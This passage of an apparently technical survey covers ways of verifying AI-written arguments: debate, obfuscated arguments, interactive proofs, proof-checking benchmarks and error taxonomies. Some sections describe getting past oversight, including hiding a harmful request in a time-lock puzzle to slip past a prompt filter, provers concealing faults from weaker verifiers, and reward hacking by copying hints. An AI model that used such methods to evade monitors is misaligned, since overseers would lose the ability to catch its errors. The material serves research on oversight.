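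To get round this result, researchers must restrict the oracle, restrict the computation, or assume something about the provers. For example, Chen, Kalai and Xi give an efficient protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, but there is no reason to think human judgement is one.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two provers argue for different answers, and the verifier decides which one wins. In the example of the company records, an opponent could name the record with the violation, and the verifier would need to ask the expert only about that record. Debate covers every problem in PSPACE, and the result holds for any oracle. But debate assumes that one of the two provers argues for the correct answer. Guan and colleagues object that we most need oversight when we don't know whether we can trust any of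 the models.

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob knows that N isn't prime, because a standard test can show this quickly without finding a factor. But to win the debate, he must say which range contains a factor, and for some numbers of this size nobody knows a practical way to find out. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice can win because her claim about that range is true.

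This is an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts that are hard to check. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had appeared unplanned in debate experiments. The original theory avoided the problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob could find the factor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part.

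In the example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice gains almost nothing by choosing a range that she knows has no factor, since Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1 percentage points. But 1,000 chances of 0.1% can add up to certainty that one of the ranges contains a factor, so Bob's probabilities don't support Alice's conclusion and her argument fails.

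The new rules also make some correct arguments fail. If N were prime, Bob could give the same probabilities, and Alice's argument would fail again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. An honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. Without one, she may lose even though she is right and have to look for a different argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

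Soundness doesn't require stability, but soundness here is weaker than in a classical interactive proof. An honest estimator with compute comparable to a dishonest prover's can win against it on average, but false claims can still succeed on some questions. The proof constructs the estimator for one fixed prover, by playing that prover against itself, so in practice training would have to find an equally good one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

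### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues' method doesn't need an honest prover. It applies to computations that are robust to a few wrong oracle answers. A computation is ε-robust on a given input if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. Suppose a claim is accepted if more than half of 1,000 oracle judgements support it. If 700 do, changing up to 199 of them can't reverse the result, so the computation is 0.199-robust. But if the computation checks whether any of 1,000 records shows a violation, and exactly one does, changing the oracle's answer about that record reverses the result.

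Robustness makes random spot checks effective:

1. The prover works out a complete list of claimed oracle answers.
2. It proves that these answers lead to the output it claims. The proof can use ordinary algebraic methods, because the list has replaced the oracle.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random and asks the oracle whether they are right.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the list's entries must be wrong. For ε = 0.1, the verifier needs to check only 18 entries, since the chance that all 18 are correct is below 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%.

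The prover must commit to the list before it learns which entries the verifier will check, but the list is too long for the verifier to read. Guan and colleagues solve this by rewinding the prover. An AI model runs on a computer, so the verifier can save the model's state once the model has worked out the list, ask about one entry, restore the saved state and ask about another. The prover never sees the other questions, so its answers can't depend on them. This fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

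Their main theorem covers a computation with n input bits, m output bits and S steps. The verifier reads a description of the computation once and can then reuse it for any input on which the computation is ε-robust. Leaving out factors that grow only slowly:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a correct output.
- No dishonest prover, whatever its computing power, gets a wrong output accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the protocol 26 times reduces this to less than one in a trillion.
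- The number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on S.
- The verifier's running time is proportional to n + m + 1/ε, and the honest prover's to n + m + S + 1/ε.

One test of the protocol used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that guesses a digit from six of the picture's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran this classifier on many random sets of six pixels and checked whether most of the guesses matched a given digit. The number of guesses ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Throughout this range, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, with at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong output. With 67 million guesses, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as running it directly.

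The number of queries stayed the same because the computations were about equally robust at every size, with ε around 0.31. Guan and colleagues chose 50 pictures on which the smallest computation was robust enough. They acknowledge that this task doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could estimate a majority by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the oracle's answers than count them, which their experiment did not test.

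Most step-by-step arguments are not robust in this sense. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, an expert judges each one, and the verifier should accept only if all are valid. If only one step is invalid, changing the judgement on that step turns a rejection into an acceptance. The theorem then provides no protection unless somebody can restructure the argument so that no single judgement decides the outcome.

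All these oracle protocols also treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If an expert, or a language model in the expert's place, accepts a plausible but false step, the result will include that mistake. An oracle must also give the same answer to the same question every time, which people often don't. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

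## Must a verifier that cannot be fooled already be able to solve the task?

The protocols with an oracle leave the difficult judgements to an expert. A verifier with no expert to ask has to make those judgements itself, which suggests that it needs to be as capable as the prover.

One argument for this view is that a verifier that never makes a mistake can be turned into a solver. To solve a problem, we give the verifier every possible text in order of length and stop at the first one it accepts. Completeness ensures that the search ends if the problem has a correct argument, and soundness ensures that the accepted text is correct. So solving differs from verifying only in the computation needed for the search, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. The P versus NP question, which is still open, asks whether a clever method can always avoid that search, so that a computer could quickly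 solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

The verifier has to be extremely reliable for this search to work. If it accepts one wrong text in a million, and the search passes through billions of wrong texts before the first correct one, the search will almost certainly end with a wrong argument.

### What "by a standard argument" can hide

Informal arguments provide another reason to think that verifying requires solving, and this one involves no search. Compare two short proofs.

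- **Digits.** Claim: for every positive integer k, some prime has exactly k digits. Proof: "By a standard argument, for every positive integer n there is a prime greater than n and at most 2n. Let n = 10ᵏ⁻¹. This prime has k digits."
- **Square roots.** Claim: for every positive integer k, some prime has a square root between k and k + 1. Proof: "By a standard argument, for every positive integer n there is a prime between n² and (n + 1)². Let n = k. The square root of this prime lies between k and k + 1."

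The digits proof relies on a theorem that Pafnuty Chebyshev proved in 1852, while the square roots proof relies on Legendre's conjecture, which is still unproved. Examples don't distinguish the proofs, because both statements hold for every n that anyone has tried (for instance, the prime 101 lies between 10² and 11²). The wording doesn't help either, because the square roots proof replaces the whole difficult part with "by a standard argument", and its other sentences only restate the claim.

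Suppose the standard s counts an argument as correct whenever somebody could in principle supply the missing steps. A perfect verifier for this standard would have to be able to determine whether any given claim has a proof, because we could pair any claim with the one-line argument "By a standard argument, the claim is true" and ask for a verdict. Under a stricter standard, which allows only gaps that an expert could fill in ten minutes, the verifier needs to solve only problems of that size. The skill it needs therefore depends on the largest gap the standard permits.

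A similar difficulty arises for verifiers that score an argument step by step. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. But we may have to solve the rest of the puzzle to decide whether a 5 belongs in one cell of a half-empty grid. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) constructs a family of problems and proves that a program can quickly check complete answers to them, while judging a single step of a partial answer is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. The theorem is about judging whether a step can still lead to a solution, but checking that a step follows from earlier ones may be much easier.

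### Why a verifier may need less skill than a solver

Trying possible answers until the verifier accepts one turns it into a solver, but this search may take exponential time. A logic puzzle with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible answers. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. Good solvers do much better than trying every answer, but no known method is fast on all such puzzles. Similarly, running Lean's proof checker on every possible proof would in principle find a proof of any provable statement, but in practice the checker alone does not find proofs.

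Soundness alone doesn't imply any ability to solve problems, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. A verifier that accepts only sums it has recalculated is also sound. The argument that a sound verifier must already be able to solve the task depends on the verifier also accepting correct arguments for hard problems.

The verifier can also reject both proofs about primes and ask the prover for the missing arguments. An honest prover can then write out Chebyshev's proof for the claim about digits. Nobody can yet supply the missing argument for the claim about square roots, so the verifier rejects that proof without having to know whether Legendre's conjecture is true.

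*Trust but Verify* describes this division of labour, in which the prover constructs the proof and the verifier checks each step locally. It requires an "effective verifier", which can confirm valid answers and identify errors before it stops checking. A language model with no further training is not guaranteed to meet this requirement. The protocol gave strong results on chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover.

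Filling every gap also makes arguments longer, and learned verifiers can misjudge long arguments. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested four leading models on 50 machine-generated proofs averaging more than 200 subproofs each, many of them nested. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged 69% of the proofs correctly. Since 41 of the 50 were correct, answering "correct" every time would have scored 82%. Newer models may do better, but these proofs had no gaps and were still hard to check because of their length and structure.

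The argument for yes applies only when the verifier accepts correct arguments for hard problems and either a search is feasible or the standard of acceptance makes the verifier fill large gaps. The argument for no applies only when honest provers can write out every step in a form the verifier can check, and the verifier stays accurate over all those steps. Formal proofs can meet both conditions for no, but informal arguments may meet neither. Someone must also have specified what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that applying a specification means judging something already present, while writing one means generating it from scratch, so the usual advantage of verifying over solving doesn't extend to writing specifications.

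### Do models verify better than they solve?

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Each model's verdicts matched those of human annotators on a larger share of steps than the model had got right. This shows only that the models did better than a verifier that accepted every step, which would match the annotators on exactly the steps that were right. The paper nonetheless takes the result as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving.

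The gap in difficulty between verifying and solving varies by task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models verify more accurately on tasks they solve more accurately. Sudoku and logic puzzles were easier to verify than to solve, while checking a matrix product took much the same knowledge as calculating it. The paper attributes this to the lack of a shortcut for checking matrix products, but Freivalds' check is one when the matrices are large. A task can therefore seem as hard to verify as to solve because the verifier doesn't use an easier method. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a gap only under some conditions, which depend on how well the training data covered the fact.

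Weaker models come fairly close to stronger ones at verifying competition proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared four open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs a verifier accepts and the share of wrong proofs it rejects. It ranged from 76.6% for the weakest open model to 87.7% for Gemini.

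In one common failure, the verifier filled a gap in the proof by inventing the missing justification, then accepted the proof. Naik and colleagues used another model to search for instructions that would prevent such failures. One instruction told the verifier not to fill gaps itself. Another told it not to accept phrases such as "by a standard argument". A third made use of the verifier's tendency to fill gaps by asking it to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed repairs.

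The open model GPT-OSS-120B identified all but 3 of 140 errors under at least one of twelve such instructions, but only 108 under the strictest one. Some instructions also led it to reject more than a third of correct proofs. Voting across a revised set of instructions better balanced missed errors against rejected correct proofs, and raised the score of another open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5% to 85.2% on one collection. Nobody had trained a model to write proofs that would deceive these verifiers, so the results measure ordinary accuracy rather than soundness.

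The ability to solve problems may matter more for rejecting wrong proofs than for accepting correct ones. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models' skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their skill at rejecting invalid proofs, but only 0.21 with their overall score as verifiers.

Verifying is also harder when a model judges its own work. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research in theoretical computer science, reports that a model judges its own proofs poorly but other models' proofs competently. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without telling them who had written the answers. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient it was and how convincing the answers were. A verifier can therefore be as capable as the prover and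 still be easy to fool, because it makes the same mistakes.

### What a robust detector implies

The argument that turns a verifier into a solver has a precise counterpart for images. A detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust at distance ε around a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. Many researchers thought that detecting altered pictures would be much easier than classifying them. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, given unlimited computing power. The classifier works as follows:

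1. It runs the detector on the altered picture x′. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector doesn't reject, and returns the label of that picture.

If x′ lies within ε/2 of x, the search will succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so it must give that picture the right label. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but correct only one.

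The search in step 2 is far too slow to use, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no additional training data, and he argues that current robust classifiers seem limited by data rather than computing power. If so, we should be suspicious of a detector that implies an astonishingly good classifier, even a slow one.

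Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, the claims for one detector implied 75% robust accuracy at ℓ2 distance 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors. Tramèr acknowledges that his theorem doesn't prove such claims false, since a detector might be a real breakthrough.

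The theorem doesn't apply directly to arguments. Its proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and an original input with a known label, but a prover who writes an argument from scratch doesn't start from such an input.

Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a hard theorem in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is 99.3%. A sound and complete verifier would pick out a correct one, so the model and verifier together would solve the problem almost every time. Anyone who claims to have such a verifier should therefore be able to demonstrate a much stronger solver. More attempts should also never make the results worse. In the experiment of Cobbe and colleagues, results began to fall beyond about 400 candidates, so the verifier they used was not sound and complete.

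### Filters weaker than the model they screen

Cryptography offers another argument that a weak verifier must fail. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that screen a language model's prompts or outputs for harm. They prove that, for some models, a prompt filter cannot work if it runs much faster than the model itself.

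The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a long computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. It also can't reject every prompt, because it must let innocent ones through.

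Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof are contrived. They also prove a result for output filters, which holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. This result assumes a measure of harm that the filter can't access, much like the oracles in the impossibility results for interactive proofs.

Unlike these filters, a verifier of arguments can reject any argument it can't follow, so a locked puzzle gives it no reason to accept a claim. The theorem is more relevant to verifiers that accept a text because they find nothing wrong with it, since a prover with more computing power may be able to hide a fault where they can't find it. The results therefore show that some screening tasks are impossible for a weaker filter, not that every sound verifier must match the prover.

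### What audits add to the training record

Moya and colleagues showed that the training record isn't enough to determine whether a verifier accepted any errors during training. They also proved that, even if we know it accepted some, the record isn't enough to identify them reliably. Any method that uses only the record to label an accepted response as right or wrong could mislabel that response at least half the time, depending on which answers are actually correct.

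Adjusting training using only the record also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Suppose the verifier accepts two groups of responses, and only one group is correct. The record would be the same whichever group was correct, so an update that makes one group rarer could be reducing either errors or correct responses.

Audits break this symmetry. Moya and colleagues' method lowers the probability of responses that failed an audit, but removes any part of this update that would change how fast acceptance rises. Any probability this correction takes from accepted errors therefore goes to correct responses. This guarantee assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct response, and that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces.

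A test of the method used the task of replacing digits, with a verifier that checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct responses was 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them. Partial audits may have worked so well because copying the hint was a single behaviour, and penalising some instances discouraged the rest. Errors in proofs are likely to have less in common with each other.

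The limits on the record apply to arguments as well as digits, because the proofs of these limits don't depend on what the responses contain. The proofs don't require the verifier to be able to solve the task, but somebody has to recognise the errors that the verifier accepts. A program can do this for strings of digits, but a research-level proof may need an expert.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues tried to pass most of this expert work to the model. Their training of DeepSeekMath-V2 began with 17,503 contest problems that required proofs, and proceeded as follows:

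1. A language model wrote proofs, and mathematicians gave a sample of them a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted its score as s′. It earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|.
3. Mathematicians also rated some of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce their ratings. From then on, the verifier's reward was multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
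4. The generator wrote a proof and an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on how well the assessment matched that score and on whether the flaws it reported were real.

Under this scheme, a generator that writes a worthless proof and rates it worthless can earn 0.24, while one that rates the same proof perfect earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate rating earns 1. But a wrong proof that fools the verifier also earns 1 if the generator rates it correct, so the reward encourages agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong.

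The marking rules are strict about gaps. A proof can't receive full marks if it cites a result from a paper without proving it, so the prover has to supply the missing work. This leaves the verifier less to solve for itself, but the rules also mark down some proofs that mathematicians would accept.

Adding the meta-verifier to training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, while the verifier's proof scores remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier's instructions are to check only the flaws that an analysis reports, so it must treat an analysis as reasonable even if the analysis finds nothing wrong with an obviously flawed proof. It therefore protects honest provers from invented criticisms, but only the score reward penalises the verifier for missing an error.

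The verifier had to improve along with the generator, which began to write proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single reading. These proofs also took people longer to mark. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

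Repeated readings help with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the verifier cannot detect the flaw, every reading will miss it. The proof will then be labelled correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept the flaw.

For the hardest contest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the model had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of the 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human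 score was 90.

The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. This suggests that its verdicts were reliable on these contests, although 24 problems are too few to rule out that it occasionally accepts a flawed proof. Because the same model wrote and checked the proofs, we can't infer from these results whether a model unable to solve the problems could have checked the solutions equally well.

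## How much of the space of errors does a list of error types cover?

A verifier that can't solve a problem can still look for particular mistakes in a solution, such as a premise that assumes the conclusion. If its builders list the mistakes it should find, they can make and test the limited claim that it rejects every argument containing a listed mistake. Such a list is a partial threat model, meaning it covers only some of the wrong arguments a prover could submit.

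### From a list to a threat model

Guo and colleagues, who found so much faulty reasoning behind right answers, built a verifier called ParaStepVerifier that works from a list. It splits a solution into steps and asks a language model about each one. For each of m error types, e_j is 1 if the model finds an error of type j in the step, and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict on the step is

V = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_m)

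A single detected error makes the product 0. The verifier accepts the solution only if V is 1 for every step.

If a step contains only an error of some unlisted type, every e_j is 0 and V is 1, even when all the detectors are perfect. The formula therefore defines correctness only if unlisted errors never occur without a listed one. As a threat model, it lets the prover write anything, as long as every wrong argument contains at least one listed error, which is enough for the verifier to reject it.

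Guo and colleagues list five types of error: guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and logical fallacies. The last type includes any flawed reasoning that the other four don't cover. This makes the list complete by definition, but a detector for that type would have to recognise every error that nobody has named, which is the original problem. Human annotators put 59.8% of the flawed solutions under logical fallacies, 34.1% under guessing and about 6% under the other three types. The verifier's instructions omit calculation errors because other tools can often catch them.

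Naming the types still helped. Guo and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are actually flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the verifier flags. Adding the list to the step-by-step method raised F1 from 57.6% to 74.3% with QwQ-32B as the underlying model, and from 73.7% to 83.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With o1-mini, F1 rose only from 68.6% to 71.4% overall, and it fell from 86.2% to 77.2% on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A list may sometimes cause a model to miss errors it would otherwise have caught.

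### Do different lists agree?

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind ParaStepVerifier) defines ten failure modes and an "Others" class. A language model then used these classes to label the faults in proofs that ten models had written for 200 problems. Kong and colleagues sorted failed proofs of problems in AdvancedMathBench, their collection of university-level problems, into four broad categories and "Other".

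Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had a language model write the list. A panel of other models had already found defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. The model built the list in three passes:

1. It read the defects in batches and added a new entry only when a defect fitted none of the existing ones.
2. It merged entries that were nearly the same, then froze the list.
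3. It assigned every defect to one of the frozen entries.

The resulting list has 8 categories and 56 subcategories. Wang and colleagues present it as a demonstration and warn that another run could produce slightly different labels.

The table shows where six common errors belong according to the definitions in each list.

| Error | ParaStepVerifier | *Litmus Test* | AdvancedMathBench | *Reasoning Jury* |
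|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the conclusion | Circular reasoning | Circular reasoning | Reasoning | Proof methodology |
| Generalising from a few cases | Guessing | Over-generalization | Reasoning | Proof methodology |
| Arithmetic slip | Calculation | Logic violation | Reasoning | Computation |
| Using a theorem without checking its conditions | Logical fallacies | Hidden assumption | Assumption | Proof methodology |
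| Leaving out a case | Logical fallacies | Wrong division or boundary neglect | Structural or reasoning | Combinatorial reasoning or proof methodology |
| Proving a different statement | Logical fallacies | Proving a weaker claim | Strategy | Problem interpretation |

All four lists mention circular reasoning, but they divide up the other errors differently. Even within one list, an error can fit several types. Euclid's proof with the minus sign fails only when the list of primes contains nothing but 2. In Wang and colleagues' list, this error could count as an invalid boundary condition, an incomplete case analysis or an incorrect claim about a mathematical fact. The label doesn't matter if the verifier rejects the proof, but it affects counts of how common each type is.

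A list of error types also depends on which solutions its makers examined. An and colleagues often saw models cite theorems that don't exist, but none of the 56 subcategories is specifically about invented citations, probably because contest solutions rarely cite anything. The frequencies of error types also differ between studies. Guessing accounts for 34.1% of the flawed solutions in the data of Guo and colleagues. Wang and colleagues sorted 3,384 defects in solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, and the two subcategories closest to guessing made up 2.2% of them. The two groups studied different models and problems, and Guo and colleagues counted solutions while Wang and colleagues counted defects.

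### Listed errors that verifiers miss

A wrong argument can get past a list-based verifier because its error isn't listed, or because the verifier fails to detect a listed error. Suppose a list covers 95% of errors, and the verifier catches 80% of the listed ones and none of the others. It then misses 24% of all errors, made up of the 5% that aren't listed and another 19% that are.

AdvancedMathBench shows this pattern. Its collection of 888 proofs comes with expert verdicts, so Kong and colleagues could sort the wrong proofs that two verifiers accepted:

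| Category of error | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy (wrong goal or misread problem) | 11 | 34 |
| Assumption (unsupported premise or misapplied theorem) | 1 | 5 |
| Reasoning (unjustified leap, circularity, false claim or miscalculation) | 74 | 152 |
| Structural (incomplete argument or wrong reference to an earlier step) | 25 | 59 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
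| Total | 112 | 251 |

The four named categories cover all but one of the accepted proofs in each column, but mainly because they are so broad. "False claim" fits most wrong proofs, and telling a verifier to look for false claims does little to help it find them. A narrow type such as "divides by an expression that may be zero" specifies exactly what to check but covers few errors, so a list of narrow types must be very long to cover a wide range of them.

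GPT-5.5 accepted about a third as many strategy errors as the weaker verifier, and about half as many reasoning errors. A reader can find some strategy errors by comparing the proof's goal with the problem, but has to follow the argument to find a bad inference. A model that rarely makes a certain kind of error can still miss it when checking proofs. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when writing proofs were structural, but it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors.

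A verifier may also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to match the experts' analysis. Counting rejections alone can therefore overstate how many errors a verifier finds.

Researchers can measure how well verifiers detect a given type of error by planting errors of that type. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target mark between 0 and 7 for each new solution, then inserted errors that would lose the right number of points under the marking scheme. An error in a fundamental step could also lose points in later steps that relied on it. The result, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions, each marked by two experts.

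The experts gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The experts often differed by a point or more on how much to deduct for an error, even though someone had planted each error deliberately.

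Their own grading method has a model argue for each possible mark and then judge how fair each case is, making more attempts for the marks that look most promising. It improved kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader, the best earlier method, without changing the underlying model. However, planted errors can only test the deductions that a marking scheme lists. A prover that tries a different approach to the theorem can make mistakes that the scheme doesn't include.

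Formal proofs make it possible to plant errors without any doubt about the labels. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, paired correct Lean proofs with wrong answers made in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- changing a single detail of a correct proof, such as which hypothesis a step uses;
- adding comments to a wrong proof that defend its reasoning;
- giving Python code in place of a Lean proof;
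- making mistakes typical of theorem-proving models, such as applying a lemma wrongly;
- writing a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

Only the first and fourth describe ways of being wrong. Confident comments and great length are ways of hiding an error, and they can accompany any error. A list that includes both errors and ways of hiding them therefore has to cover their combinations.

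Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose the correct proof both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 59.8%, although it had helped to write the wrong answers. The best of the models specialised in proving theorems scored 24.4%. Lean's checker, which needs no list of errors, rejects all the wrong proofs in the four Lean groups and would also reject wrong proofs of kinds not on the list.

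### Training on more varied errors

Researchers can try to train a verifier on as many different errors as possible instead of listing them. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proofs and how it wrote them. For example, models wrote proofs from scratch, rephrased reference proofs, or filled in key steps removed from them. Filling in missing steps produced subtler errors, closer to those that people make. The training set had 20,904 labelled proofs.

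On a separate set of 238 human-labeled proofs, training raised the largest verifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% and the smallest's from 71.6% to 76.8%. Both also improved on test sets built by other researchers.

The labelling method limited which errors the verifiers could learn from. Three language models gave five judgments of each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if all five agreed. This rule discarded wrong proofs that only some judges caught, which are useful examples of subtle errors. If all the judges missed an error, the proof entered the data labelled as correct. People checked samples from 30 batches and threw out 12 whose labels were too unreliable. In the other 18, human verdicts agreed with the models' labels 94.3% of the time on average.

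Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, had a model search for errors that the verifier would miss. A generator takes a correct step from a known solution and rewrites it, and a process reward model judges whether the new step is correct. The rewards are:

| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
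| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Training alternates between the two models, which both start from Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the reward model's examples are original correct steps. The rest are corrupted steps from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect errors it learned to detect earlier. The generator also gets an extra reward for variety, which discourages it from repeating one successful kind of corruption.

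Juneja and colleagues tested the reward model by having it help other models choose each step of a mathematics solution from up to five candidates. On average, the solvers' accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier reward model, and the gain reached 5.3 points on problems unlike those used in training. These figures show that the reward model gives better guidance on ordinary solutions, but they don't measure how often a prover trained against it could fool it. Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, but don't claim that their training finds it.

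The game doesn't need a list of errors, but it needs a way to decide whether a rewritten step is wrong. Juneja and colleagues use a program that compares the step with the reference solution on similarity of wording, names and numbers, and the order of operations, so the generator can be rewarded only for errors this program can detect. The generator also alters one step at a time, so it can't plan a whole argument that is well reasoned but directed at the wrong goal. Yet such strategy errors were the largest group among GPT-5.5's own failures in AdvancedMathBench, at 43.6%.

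### Estimating what a list misses

The Good–Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much a list of error types leaves out. If n₁ types appear exactly once in a sample of N errors, the chance that the next error belongs to a type not yet seen is about n₁/N.

Suppose an auditor collects 200 errors at random and sorts them into classes, and 12 of the classes contain only one error each. The estimated chance that the next error belongs to a new class is 12/200, or 6%. This is because each of those 12 errors would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199, and if errors arrive at random, the next one is about as likely to be new as one picked at random from the 200. The estimate rests on only 12 classes, so it could easily be off by a couple of percentage points.

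The estimate depends on how finely the auditor divides the classes. In Zhang's programming experiment, all 55 wrong programs in the largest persistent group were different. The estimate is 100% if each distinct program is its own class, because every class then appears once, but zero if "fits the tests but not the task" is a single class. The auditor should therefore choose classes narrow enough that a verifier able to detect one member can usually detect the others. Otherwise the auditor can learn little from a low estimate about what the verifier will catch.

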